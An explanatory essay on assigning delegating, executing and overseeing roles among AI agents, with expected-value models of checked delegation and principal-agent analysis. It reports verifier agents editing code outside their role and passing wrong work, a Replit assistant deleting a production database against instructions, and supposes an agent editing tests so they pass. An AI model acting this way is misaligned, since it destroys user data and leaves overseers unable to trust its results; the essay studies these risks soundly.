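# Matching capability and reliability to the roles of delegating, executing and overseeing among AI agents

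## The three roles, and what capability and reliability mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a file editor or a command line. One of those tools can be another agent. When agents hand work to each other, someone has to decide which agent assigns it, which one does it and which one checks it. Agents differ in how often they succeed and in how they fail.

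Suppose an online shop's discount codes expire at midnight by the server's clock. The owner wants them to expire at midnight where the customer lives, and gives the job to a coding agent. That agent reads the code and writes a brief for a second agent, which edits the files. The brief says to change the expiry check, leave the price logic alone and keep the existing tests passing. A third agent compares the edited files with the brief and reports what it finds. The first agent then accepts the change or sends it back.

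The *delegator* assigns the task and accepts or rejects the result. The *delegatee*, or executing agent, carries out the task. The *overseer* is whoever checks the work, and may be a human. This arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a main agent that passes matching tasks to a *subagent*, a delegatee that works in a separate context window (the text a model has available at one time) and returns its results. The examples in an older version of the documentation include one subagent that reviews code and another that runs tests and fixes what fails.

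### One agent in two roles

One agent can hold more than one of the three roles. Most often, a delegator also checks the work it assigns. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks on the web, a main agent writes briefs for subagents. Each subagent starts with no record of the investigation so far and returns a report. The main agent is an *orchestrator*, a delegator that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Only the main agent has all the reports, so no other agent can judge whether one fits with the rest. But it cannot see a subagent's intermediate steps, so it has to judge the work from the report.

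A delegatee that tests its own code before handing it in acts as its own overseer. This takes little extra work, but the delegatee may be biased when it judges its own code. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a subagent without access to the earlier discussion when the user wants an unbiased analysis.

Roles can also merge without anyone planning it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of team, each with a planner, an executor and a verifier. In one kind, only the prompts assigned the roles, while in the other, operating-system permissions enforced them. Under enforcement, the planner could read the full requirements but not touch the code, the executor could edit the code but had only a brief, and the verifier could read the requirements and the executor's evidence before giving a verdict. The two kinds of team passed about equally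 many tasks, but verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times under prompts alone and 72 times under enforcement. A verifier that rewrites the code has become a second executor, which leaves the team without a checker. Pass rates don't show whether this has happened, and a label in a prompt is weak evidence of which role an agent is filling.

### The same model in different roles

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried every pairing of four commercial models as planner and executor on five sets of tasks. Their results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, include this square for GPT-5.4 and the much cheaper MiniMax-M2.7:

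| Share of tasks solved | GPT-5.4 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 plans | 68.2% | 76.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 plans | 48.1% | 20.2% |

GPT-5.4 scores 68.2% alone and MiniMax-M2.7 scores 20.2%, but MiniMax-M2.7 executes GPT-5.4's plans better than GPT-5.4 does. Choosing GPT-5.4 for both roles because of its higher solo score would therefore lose eight points. MiniMax-M2.7 plans poorly, whichever of the two models executes. Jiang and colleagues report that in four of the five task sets, the best model for a role differed from the best model for the task as a whole.

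The right-hand column carries a warning too. MiniMax-M2.7 has the same job in both cells, and its team's score goes from 20.2% to 76.2% with a change of planner. Part of what looks like an executor's ability therefore belongs to whoever wrote the plan. (A planner is also only half a delegator. It splits the work and writes instructions, but in these two-agent teams it does not accept or reject what comes back.)

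Kim and colleagues found a milder version of the same thing with one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's was the best executor by about three points, and OpenAI's was the best verifier. The ranking of specific line-ups changed so much between random seeds that only the averages per role are worth considering. Delegating may itself be several skills. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test for orchestrators, distinguishes between splitting a task, creating subagents and assigning them work, and combining the results.

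*Capability* here means the probability that an agent succeeds at a given kind of task in a given role, because "how capable is this model?" is too vague a question for assigning roles.

### Why reliability is something else

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's delegator can choose between two executing agents. Agent A gets 85 of 100 code changes right. Its 15 failures follow no pattern, and it may succeed at a change today and fail at the same one tomorrow. Agent B gets only 60 right, succeeding at every change that stays within one file and failing at every change that touches several. A is far more capable on average, but a delegator that has learned B's limit can send it the 60 single-file changes and get 60 correct results. If it sends the same 60 to A, it should expect about nine wrong results and can't predict which ones they will be.

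By the definition above, B is the more capable agent at single-file changes. Its reliability also lets the delegator find the boundary and count on it being in the same place next week. The delegator could not find such a boundary for A, however they sorted the tasks.

*Reliability*, then, is how consistent, robust and predictable an agent's behaviour is, and how bounded its failures are, apart from its average success rate. The four parts come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who took them from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them. In terms of the shop:

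- A consistent agent gives the same outcome when it gets the same brief again.
- A robust one copes when a tool times out or somebody renames a parameter.
- Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a usable guide to which changes will fail.
- Bounded failure, which they call safety in a narrow sense, concerns how bad things get when it does fail.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook when results are averaged. Two agents with the same success rate are not interchangeable if one fails by leaving a badly formatted file and the other by deleting the orders table. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a production database despite being instructed not to.

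They hold that all four dimensions are independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be reliable within its range. This can't be quite right at the extremes, since an agent that always succeeded would necessarily be consistent. The separation holds up better for actual agents, which fall between the extremes. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which is consistent with the two being separable.

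### Where the question comes from

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind draw heavily on the study of human organisations. They treat delegation as more than dividing up a task, because authority and responsibility pass to the delegatee along with the work, and somebody has to remain accountable for the outcome. They write that the best span of control, the number of workers one manager can handle, depends on the "relative capabilities and reliability" of the delegators, delegatees and overseers involved.

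That is very plausible, but they give no rule for what should change when the delegatee is stronger than the delegator, or for how good an overseer must be before its approval is worth having. They then name one hazard, the authority gradient, in which a large gap in ability or standing between two parties impedes communication.

The framework around that sentence has five requirements. Dynamic assessment means that a delegator keeps estimating what each candidate can do, including its current load and remaining budget, instead of trusting a reputation score. Adaptive execution means that the delegator can replace a delegatee mid-task if its performance drops. Structural transparency requires records good enough to trace a failure to its source and to tell incompetence from malice. Under scalable market coordination, agents bid for advertised tasks, and trust and reputation systems support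 the market. Systemic resilience requires strict roles, narrow permissions and enough variety among the underlying models that one fault does not bring down everything at once.

Much of this is meant for open markets in which strangers' agents do business using smart contracts, escrow and cryptographic proofs. A three-agent coding team inside one company needs little of it. The paper is also only a proposal, since Tomašev and colleagues built no system and ran no experiments. Without data, it can't prove that delegation involves intelligence, although Tomasev and Yadav (2026) use the word "prove" for that claim in a later Google Cloud blog post, *How agents can delegate better*. The paper is useful as a vocabulary and a list of things that ought to matter.

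### The task decides how much the match matters

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, including complexity, duration and cost. Four of these largely determine how carefully a delegator has to match agents to roles.

*Criticality* is the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong. A discount code that expires three hours early annoys a few customers, but a similarly small mistake in the code that charges their cards is more serious. *Uncertainty* is ambiguity about the environment, the inputs or the chance of success. When a task is short, unimportant and well understood, almost any match of agents to roles will do. The paper recommends simply executing such a task, because negotiating, specifying and verifying would take more effort than the task is worth.

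*Verifiability* is how difficult and resource-intensive it is to check the outcome. With a formal proof or a good set of tests, the delegator can rely on the check and use an agent that it has little reason to trust. Open-ended research has no such check, so the delegator needs either a trusted delegatee or resource-intensive oversight.

Which of the two invented agents is the better delegatee depends on what the overseer can detect. If the shop has a test suite that catches every wrong change, A is the better choice despite its erratic failures. It gets 85 changes right the first time, and a second attempt at the other 15 should fix about 13 more if A's failures are independent between attempts. B will fail at the same 40 however often it tries. Without the test suite, B is safer, as long as it is kept to single-file changes.

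*Reversibility* is the degree to which a task's effects can be undone. Version control can undo a bad edit in a minute, but an email telling forty thousand customers that their codes have lapsed can't be recalled. In the framework, reversibility governs the response to failure. A reversible failure may trigger automatic reassignment to another agent, whereas a failure in an irreversible and highly critical task should lead to an immediate stop or a call to a human. A poor match on a reversible task can therefore be fixed with a retry. If the task is irreversible, the match has to be right from the start, or the overseer has to approve the action before it happens.

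Uncertainty makes this harder because a success rate measured on familiar tasks is a weaker predictor of success on unfamiliar ones. The paper recommends avoiding fixed plans for uncertain or long tasks and reassigning work as evidence comes in. It gives no scale or threshold for any of the four properties, so two delegators could rate the same task differently and both claim to follow the paper.

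### Contract-first decomposition

A delegator has more control over verifiability than over the other three properties, because it can change how it divides the work. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call *contract-first decomposition*, a delegator may hand over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If a part is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

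Suppose the shop's owner asks for a checkout page that is "less annoying". No test can check for that. The delegator might split the request into a page that loads within one second, an error message that names the field the customer got wrong, and friendlier wording. A machine can check the first two. The third needs to be split further, perhaps into a limit on sentence length and a list of banned technical terms, and even then part of it is still a matter of taste.

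In the paper's scheme, the delegator draws up several such splits, matches each to the available delegatees, and gets estimates of success rate, cost and duration before choosing one. It then writes a specification that fixes roles, resource limits and how often to report progress, and keeps the rejected splits in case circumstances change.

Splitting a task into small, checkable pieces makes the delegatee's job easier and the delegator's harder, because the delegator has to think of the checks in advance. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an earlier system with much the same structure. A planner writes instructions for executors that never receive the overall task, and the executors return structured outputs for verifiers to check. Because each subtask is narrow, the executors could run on GPT-4o mini, which was small and cheap even then.

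The principle has limits, one of which its proponents concede. Tomasev and Yadav write that ideally everything in the plan can be reliably graded, but that this may not always be possible, and where it isn't they would use human judgement. That is sensible, but it turns a requirement into a preference. Pieces can also pass their checks individually and still not work together. For example, the faster checkout page may have become faster by dropping the script that produces the new error messages. Somebody still has to check the assembled result, usually the orchestrator, the agent that split up the task.

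The third difficulty is that whether a task is verifiable depends on who verifies it. Every task in *TeamBench* comes with a script that decides whether the submission passes, so these are the kind of tasks that contract-first decomposition calls for. The verifying agents had the full requirements and the executor's evidence but had to reach their own verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that they approved 49.4% of the submissions that the script rejected, or 22.3% if one also counts the runs in which the verifier never delivered a verdict. Splitting work until a test could check every piece therefore helps a delegator much less than intended if the agent doing the checking does not run the test.

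## When delegating with a check beats doing the task oneself

The verifiers in *TeamBench* approved about half of the wrong submissions they judged. A check this unreliable might still be good enough, depending on how often the delegatee is wrong, how much harm an accepted error does, and how much effort the task would take the delegator.

### The value of a checked delegation

Let *p* be the probability that the delegatee succeeds. Let *a* be the share of correct results that the overseer accepts, so that 1 − *a* is its *false rejection rate*. Let *d* be its *detection rate*, the share of wrong results that it rejects. Accepted correct work is worth V, an accepted error costs L, and a rejected result is worth nothing. That gives four possible outcomes:

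| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result is correct | probability p·a, worth V | probability p(1 − a), worth 0 |
| Result is wrong | probability (1 − p)(1 − d), costs L | probability (1 − p)d, worth 0 |

Weighting each outcome by its probability and subtracting the costs gives the expected value of the delegation:

U = p·a·V − (1 − p)(1 − d)·L − costs

The costs are what the delegatee and the overseer charge or consume, plus the effort of writing the brief. Without an overseer, the delegator accepts everything, so a = 1 and d = 0. This version also applies when the delegator does the task itself, with its own success rate and cost.

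Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct change to the shop's code is worth $100 and a wrong one that goes live costs $300. The delegator gets 90% of changes right and spends $30 on each. The delegatee gets 80% right and costs $5 per change. An overseer costs another $5 per change and accepts 95% of correct work.

| Option | Accepted correct work | Accepted errors | Costs | Expected value |
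| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegator does it | 90 | −30 | −30 | 30 |
| Delegate, no check | 80 | −60 | −5 | 15 |
| Delegate, check with d = 0.80 | 76 | −12 | −10 | 54 |
| Delegate, check with d = 0.40 | 76 | −36 | −10 | 30 |

The delegatee is worse at the task than the delegator, and delegating without a check halves the expected value. With the better overseer checking the work, the expected value is 24 higher than when the delegator works alone. Lower costs add 20 and fewer accepted errors add 18, but 14 is lost because fewer correct changes get through.

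Checked delegation ties with doing the task oneself at a detection rate of 40%. Below this break-even detection rate, the delegator should keep the task. The *TeamBench* verifiers rejected about 51% of the wrong submissions they judged, so they would slightly exceed the break-even rate if they also accepted 95% of correct work.

### When the check pays for itself

Whether to check a delegated task at all is a different comparison. The check pays when the errors it stops are worth more than the good work it throws away plus its own cost:

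(1 − p)·d·L > p(1 − a)·V + cost of the check

With d = 0.80, the left side is 48 and the right side is 9. A detection rate of just over 15% would be enough for the check to help. An overseer that catches 30% of errors therefore improves the delegation, but not by enough to make delegating better than the delegator doing the task itself.

Suppose instead that an accepted error costs 30 rather than 300, perhaps because the change affects only an internal page. Having the delegator do the task alone is then worth 57, delegating without a check 69, and delegating with a check 64.8. Delegating without a check is now the best option, even though the agents' abilities haven't changed. The check prevents only 4.8 in losses but still costs 9.

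With the weaker overseer, at 40%, the delegator should delegate without a check when an error costs less than 112.50, delegate with a check when it costs between 112.50 and 300, and do the task itself above 300. With the overseer at 80%, doing the task oneself is never the best option. So who should execute the task can depend on the quality of the overseer.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives the same three options from a more general model, in which a worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check. For a given amount of checking, the value of delegating changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so it is best to delegate either none of the work or all of it. A very small change in the worker's ability to check can therefore switch the worker from one option to another.

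They also show that a more capable AI can lower the quality of the work. This happens when a worker who is poor at checking switches from doing the task to delegating it, and bears less of the loss from errors than the employer does. An agent that chooses its own delegatees could make the same mistake if its instructions penalized running costs but not errors.

### Buying a higher detection rate

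We have so far treated the detection rate as fixed, but an overseer can usually raise it by checking for longer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) assumes that each extra minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. Checking isn't worthwhile if the delegatee errs less than 5/(600 − 10) of the time, or about 0.85%.

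Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. Lijo's formula gives about 12 minutes for a delegatee that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes for one that is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the results are still wrong after checking. Until the delegatee is reliable enough to go unchecked, greater reliability therefore saves checking time but does not improve the accepted work. This result depends on the assumed detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the share of results that were wrong after checking varied with the delegatee's error rate.

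He also tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer switched abruptly from checking nothing to checking everything as the rate rose, close to the point where the costs in its prompt broke even. This looks a lot like the sharp switches in Huang and colleagues' work. The test used only one AI model, which was told the costs, so it is weak evidence about overseers that have to guess the stakes.

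Delegating with a check also stops being worthwhile when errors are too costly. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) concerns an agent that can act on a remembered fact, pay to verify it first, or abstain. An imperfect check is worth paying for only within a range of stakes. At lower stakes the agent would act even after a bad verdict, and at higher stakes it would abstain even after a good one. In the shop's case, 5% of the changes that the better overseer accepts are wrong. Once an error costs more than 1,650, checked delegation and the delegator working alone both have negative expected value, so the shop needs a better check or should leave the code as it is.

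### Putting a price on an error

All of this requires a value for L, which few delegators have. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as the amount of money at which the user would be indifferent between suffering the error and receiving that amount. As an illustration, they estimate the price of an error in a medical diagnosis at 333 dollars, by multiplying a malpractice payout of about 500,000 dollars by a chance of roughly 1 in 1,500 that the error leads to a lawsuit.

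That figure greatly understates the harm of a wrong diagnosis because it includes only what the doctor's side pays out, not the harm to the patient, who is worse off whether or not anyone sues. The method is useful, but an organisation that used it would be estimating only its own financial risk.

A delegator often doesn't need to know exactly how much an error costs. Lijo proposes reporting the *break-even defect cost*, the cost per error at which the decision changes. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. For the shop, the choice between an unchecked delegatee and one with the better overseer changes at 56.25 dollars per error. A wrong price calculation costs more than that whether the figure is 300 or 3,000 dollars, so the shop can choose the overseer without a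 more exact estimate.

Zellinger and Thomson compared six models on hard mathematics questions. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent, or more than 10 dollars if waiting time cost 10 dollars a minute. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available.

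This is consistent with the example in which the cheaper agent won at low stakes. The better agent in that example cost 25 dollars more per task, a quarter of what the task was worth, whereas the price difference for a single mathematics answer was tiny. Using the strongest model is a good rule while the price difference is small relative to V and L. Long agentic tasks use far more computation than a single answer, so the difference may no longer be small.

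### Comparative advantage

With several tasks and several agents, the best agent for a task isn't always the one that should get it. Suppose the shop needs its tax calculation fixed and new product descriptions written, and each agent has time for only one of these tasks.

| Success rate | Tax calculation | Product descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Weak agent | 0.50 | 0.85 |

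The strong agent is better at both tasks, but it leads by 45 points on the tax calculation and only 5 on the descriptions. If it repairs the tax calculation and the weak agent writes the descriptions, the shop can expect 1.80 successes. If they swap tasks, it can expect 1.40. The strong agent should therefore take the task where its lead is larger, which is where economists would say it has a *comparative advantage*.

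If the strong agent had time for both tasks and cost no more, it should do both, for 1.85 expected successes. A company can run several copies of a model at once, so scarcity is less obvious for software than for people, and the limit is usually price. With V = 100 and L = 300 for each task and no overseer, each additional percentage point of success is worth 4 dollars. The shop should therefore pay up to 180 dollars more for the strong agent on the tax calculation, but only up to 20 dollars more on the descriptions.

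The stakes can change which task the strong agent should do. The gain from using it on a task is its margin multiplied by V + L. Its margin is nine times as large on the tax calculation as on the descriptions, so it should write the descriptions if V + L is more than nine times as large for them, as it might be if they contain allergy warnings. A delegator that ranks agents by success rate alone will overlook this difference in stakes.

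The *assignment problem* is to find the best match between a set of agents and a set of tasks. Each pairing of an agent with a task has a value, and the aim is to give each agent a different task so that the total value is as high as possible. Ten agents and ten tasks allow more than 3.6 million matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. The problem becomes harder to solve exactly when agents have budgets and tasks differ in size.

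Language models can try to match tasks to workers themselves. *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) compares their allocations with the optimum from the Hungarian algorithm. A planning model allocated tasks better when it had explicit information about each worker's capabilities, particularly when some workers were weak. A delegator can also run the algorithm as a tool, but the hard part is estimating the values it needs for each pairing of worker and task.

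The grid also assumes that the value of one cell doesn't depend on the others. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how this fails when one check can cover several steps. In their model a person either does a step by hand or has an AI do it and checks the output, repeating until it is right. If an attempt takes time *t* to prompt and check and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is t/q. Their example has three steps in a row:

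| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check | AI success rate | AI alone, t/q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive, but reliable for AI | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Easy for AI | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the person should do the first two by hand and delegate only the last, for a total of 35.4. If the AI does all three and the person checks only the final output, each attempt takes 4 and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26%, so the expected total is 15.6. The AI does the second step even though it fails at it 70% of the time, because doing that step by hand would break the chain and add another checkpoint.

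That result depends on a perfect check. If the person instead accepts every correct output and a fifth of the wrong ones, more than a third of the outputs they finally accept would be wrong, because about 74% of the attempts are wrong. Demirer and colleagues find that AI use clusters in adjacent steps of real workflows, as their model predicts, but we can't infer from this how many errors get past the check.

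### When every step has to succeed

The tasks in the tax example succeed or fail separately. By contrast, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake at any one step can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, expected output is proportional to the workers' success rates multiplied together.

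Suppose there are two jobs, each with two steps that must both succeed, and four agents, two that succeed 90% of the time and two that succeed 60% of the time. If each strong agent is paired with a weak one, each pair completes its job with probability 0.54, for an expected total of 1.08 jobs. If the strong agents work together, they complete their job with probability 0.81 and the weak pair completes the other with probability 0.36, for an expected total of 1.17. A strong agent contributes more when paired with another strong agent because its partner is less likely to fail the other step.

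In a variant of Kremer's model where work passes through stages and a mistake destroys the item and all the work already in it, the most skilled workers belong at the end. Kremer mentions Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. The argument is weaker for agents that edit files, because version control can restore the earlier work after a late mistake.

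Kremer notes that when one worker is a backup for another, as in flying an aeroplane, it is best to match the most skilled with the least skilled instead. If each job needs only one of its two agents to succeed, the mixed pairs above complete 1.92 jobs on average and the matched pairs 1.83.

An overseer that catches errors acts as a backup, because an error gets through only if both agents fail. Better error detection is therefore worth more beside a weaker delegatee. With L = 300, raising the detection rate from 0.40 to 0.80 is worth 12 dollars beside a delegatee that succeeds 90% of the time and 48 dollars beside one that succeeds 60% of the time. Accepting correct work more reliably is worth more beside the stronger delegatee, which produces more correct work to accept. Raising the share of correct work accepted from 0.85 to 0.95 is worth 9 dollars beside the stronger delegatee and 6 dollars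 beside the weaker one. So an overseer that is good at finding errors should be paired with the weaker delegatee, and one whose main strength is rarely rejecting correct work should be paired with the stronger one.

Kremer assumed that workers make mistakes independently, but the planner and executor results of Jiang and colleagues don't fit that assumption. Replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with GPT-5.4 as planner multiplied the share of solved tasks by 1.4 when GPT-5.4 executed and by 3.8 when MiniMax-M2.7 did. If the planner's and executor's success rates multiplied, these two factors would be equal. A good plan apparently changes how hard the executor's job is. When agents depend on each other this closely, a delegator should measure how each pair performs together instead of multiplying their individual scores.

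### What the formula takes for granted

The most doubtful assumption is that the delegator knows the error rates. In the shop's example with the better overseer, delegating stops being worthwhile if the delegatee's true success rate is below about 65% rather than the assumed 80%. Lijo told his AI reviewer that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it really did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. In his model, assuming an error rate ten times too low causes nearly five times the loss of assuming one ten times too high, so it is better to trust a delegatee too little than too much.

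Detection rates are at least as hard to estimate. To show how real data could be used in their model, Huang and colleagues took one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases and the AI alone in 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician was right in 39.5% and took about a third less time. They infer that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. But the AI alone got 14 cases right and the clinician with its output got 15, so the estimate depends on a single case.

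The formula also treats *d* as a fixed property of the overseer, although it depends on whose errors the overseer is looking for. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) reports that small and large models' errors are correlated, so an overseer may miss the mistakes that a similar delegatee makes. A delegatee with its own aims may also not fail at random.

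Finally, a task can still produce value after its result is rejected. The better overseer rejects 20% of results, and the delegator can then do those tasks itself. If it still succeeds on 90% of them, the value rises from 54 to 60. The delegator could also send the task back to the delegatee until the overseer accepts a result. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the value rises to 67.5.

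But suppose the delegatee always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the other 20%. Each wrong attempt has a one in five chance of getting past the overseer, so with unlimited retries the overseer eventually accepts a wrong answer for every task the delegatee can't do. A single retry lowers the value from 54 to 46.2, and unlimited retries lower it to about 1.6, which is worse than not checking at all. A delegator should therefore allow retries freely only when it has evidence that the failures are erratic, and otherwise take the task back or give it to a different agent.

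### Tasks too small to delegate

Delegating also takes effort before anyone starts the task. Tomašev and colleagues call the total effort, from negotiation to verification, the *delegation overhead*. They call the point below which a task isn't worth that overhead the *complexity floor*. The overhead is lower when the delegator already knows a subagent's capabilities, because that subagent needs less vetting than an agent it has never worked with. Critical tasks raise the overhead because they need more monitoring whoever does them.

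Checking the output often takes up much of the time spent on a delegated task. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic professional tasks, compares an unaided expert with one who reviews a model's output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if nothing usable comes back. OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the paper's own figure for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times once the expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Even if every output were perfect, review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a better one can't raise that limit unless its work is also quicker to check.

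Part of the overhead of delegating stays the same however small the task is. In the shop's example, checked delegation beats doing the task oneself by 24 dollars. Suppose writing the brief and choosing the delegatee add a fixed cost of 6 dollars, and everything else shrinks in proportion to the task. The advantage is then gone once the task is a quarter of its original size, worth 25 dollars if done correctly. Contract-first decomposition, which keeps splitting a task until each piece can be checked, should therefore stop before the pieces get that small, unless several can share one brief.

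## Choosing between a more capable agent and a better-aligned one

The expected-value formula assigns the same loss, L, to every accepted error. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but if a delegatee is pursuing a different goal from the delegator's, its failures are biased in one direction and can look like successes.

Suppose training rewarded the shop's coding agent for passing tests. The agent can pass the tests for an easy bug by fixing it, but when a bug is hard, it may edit the test until the test passes. If the delegator measures success by counting passing tests, each test the agent weakens raises its measured success rate.

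Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. A principal (here, the delegator) has an agent (the delegatee) act on its behalf, but the agent has its own preferences and the principal can't observe everything the agent knows or does. They are *aligned* to the degree that they want the same outcomes. Perfect alignment is rare, and people delegate anyway. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of financial advisers, whose clients would rather not pay the fees but value the competence more. Even an unselfish agent can be misaligned. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) identifies the step in which the principal conveys its goals as one possible source of misalignment, so a badly written brief can be enough to cause it.

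### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), study several principals who each leave all decisions to their own agent. The agents' choices then affect each other. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road for their passengers. Things can go wrong between an agent and its principal (*control*) or among the agents (*cooperation*), and in both cases the cause can be alignment or capability:

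| | Alignment | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The car takes the motorway, but its passenger prefers the view | The car miscalculates and takes the wrong road |
| Cooperation | Each car wants the motorway to itself | The cars can't plan or communicate well enough to avoid a jam |

A car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beach road. If the other car takes the same road, it loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would average 4.

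Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* is 1 minus half the distance between the principal's and the agent's payoffs, after both have been put on a common scale. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- *Individual capability* is the share of the attainable range that an agent achieves, given what the others do. An agent that picks an option worth 6 to it, when the worst was worth 0 and the best 10, scores 0.6.
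- *Collective alignment* is the closeness of the agents' preferences to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare. Agents with stronger preferences count for more.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents get from the worst outcome of self-interested play towards the best possible one. For the cars, it is 0 if both take the motorway and 1 if they split up.

Individual capability here means an agent's skill at pursuing its own aims, whatever they are. A success rate measures results against the delegator's aims, so it mixes skill and alignment.

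The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best they could have had:

shortfall ≤ misalignment + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + remainder

The misalignment term adds up each agent's misalignment with its principal, weighted by the strength of the principal's preferences. In the bracket, w* is the highest welfare the agents themselves could reach, w₀ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium (an outcome where no agent gains by changing its choice alone), and w_ε is their welfare in the worst equilibrium when individual mistakes are allowed for. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. The remainder disappears if the agents are perfectly aligned with each other or weigh the principals' interests in the right proportions. A separate result uses collective alignment to bound the gap between the best achievable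 outcome and an ideal in which everybody gets their favourite.

No single measure of the agents is enough to guarantee a good outcome for their principals. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which each agent is individually perfect in alignment and capability, yet the only equilibrium is close to the worst outcome for the principals. In another game, tiny mistakes by individual agents move the outcome from ideal to nearly the worst.

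They also generated random games, 25 at each setting, and varied one of the four measures at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they thought was because coordination is easy in games with only about ten outcomes. The broad pattern held in larger games, where the bounds were looser. The games are tables of random payoffs, so we can't infer from them how much alignment matters among language models.

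An average over random games can also hide the case that matters most here, in which one principal and one agent have exactly opposite preferences. If the agent is perfectly capable, it picks the principal's worst option. If it has a capability of 0, it picks its own worst option, which is the principal's best. The theorem still holds in this case, but it doesn't reveal the danger, because its upper limit on the shortfall never rises as an agent becomes more capable.

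### Beliefs, values and reach

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should delegate despite being unsure what the agent believes and wants. They build their model in three stages.

In the first, the principal and agent want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. Suppose a bet pays 1 or −1 depending on which of two equally likely things is true, and the principal can choose either side. Choosing alone, the principal has an expected payoff of 0. An agent that always gives at least 80% probability to whichever is true will pick the right side and earn 1, so the principal should delegate. To be willing to delegate every possible decision, the principal needs what the paper calls total trust. This means that if the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, the principal must expect that too.

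In the second stage, the agent's values may also differ from the principal's. Delegating every decision then requires near-perfect alignment. If the principal would prefer one act to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must prefer it too.

A narrower delegation requires much less. Suppose the only decision delegated is whether to bet on rain, and the agent always forecasts either a 60% or a 40% chance. The principal thinks the agent is badly underconfident, and that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. Delegating is then at least as good as deciding alone at any odds, although the agent will turn down some bets that the principal would take if it knew the forecast.

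The third stage adds *reach*, the options and problems an agent has access to. Herrmann and colleagues describe a case where Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose among three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob can choose among those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.90. Alice would therefore gain by delegating to Bob if he charged a fee of less than 1.23, even though his interest in the fee conflicts with hers.

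This is why the last stage can favour a capable but misaligned agent. The delegator compares its own decisions on its own problems with the agent's decisions on a different set of problems. Even an agent that tries to minimise the delegator's payoff is worth using if its worst option is better for the delegator than the delegator's own best option. Greater reach can also make things much worse, because an agent with more options has access to more harmful ones.

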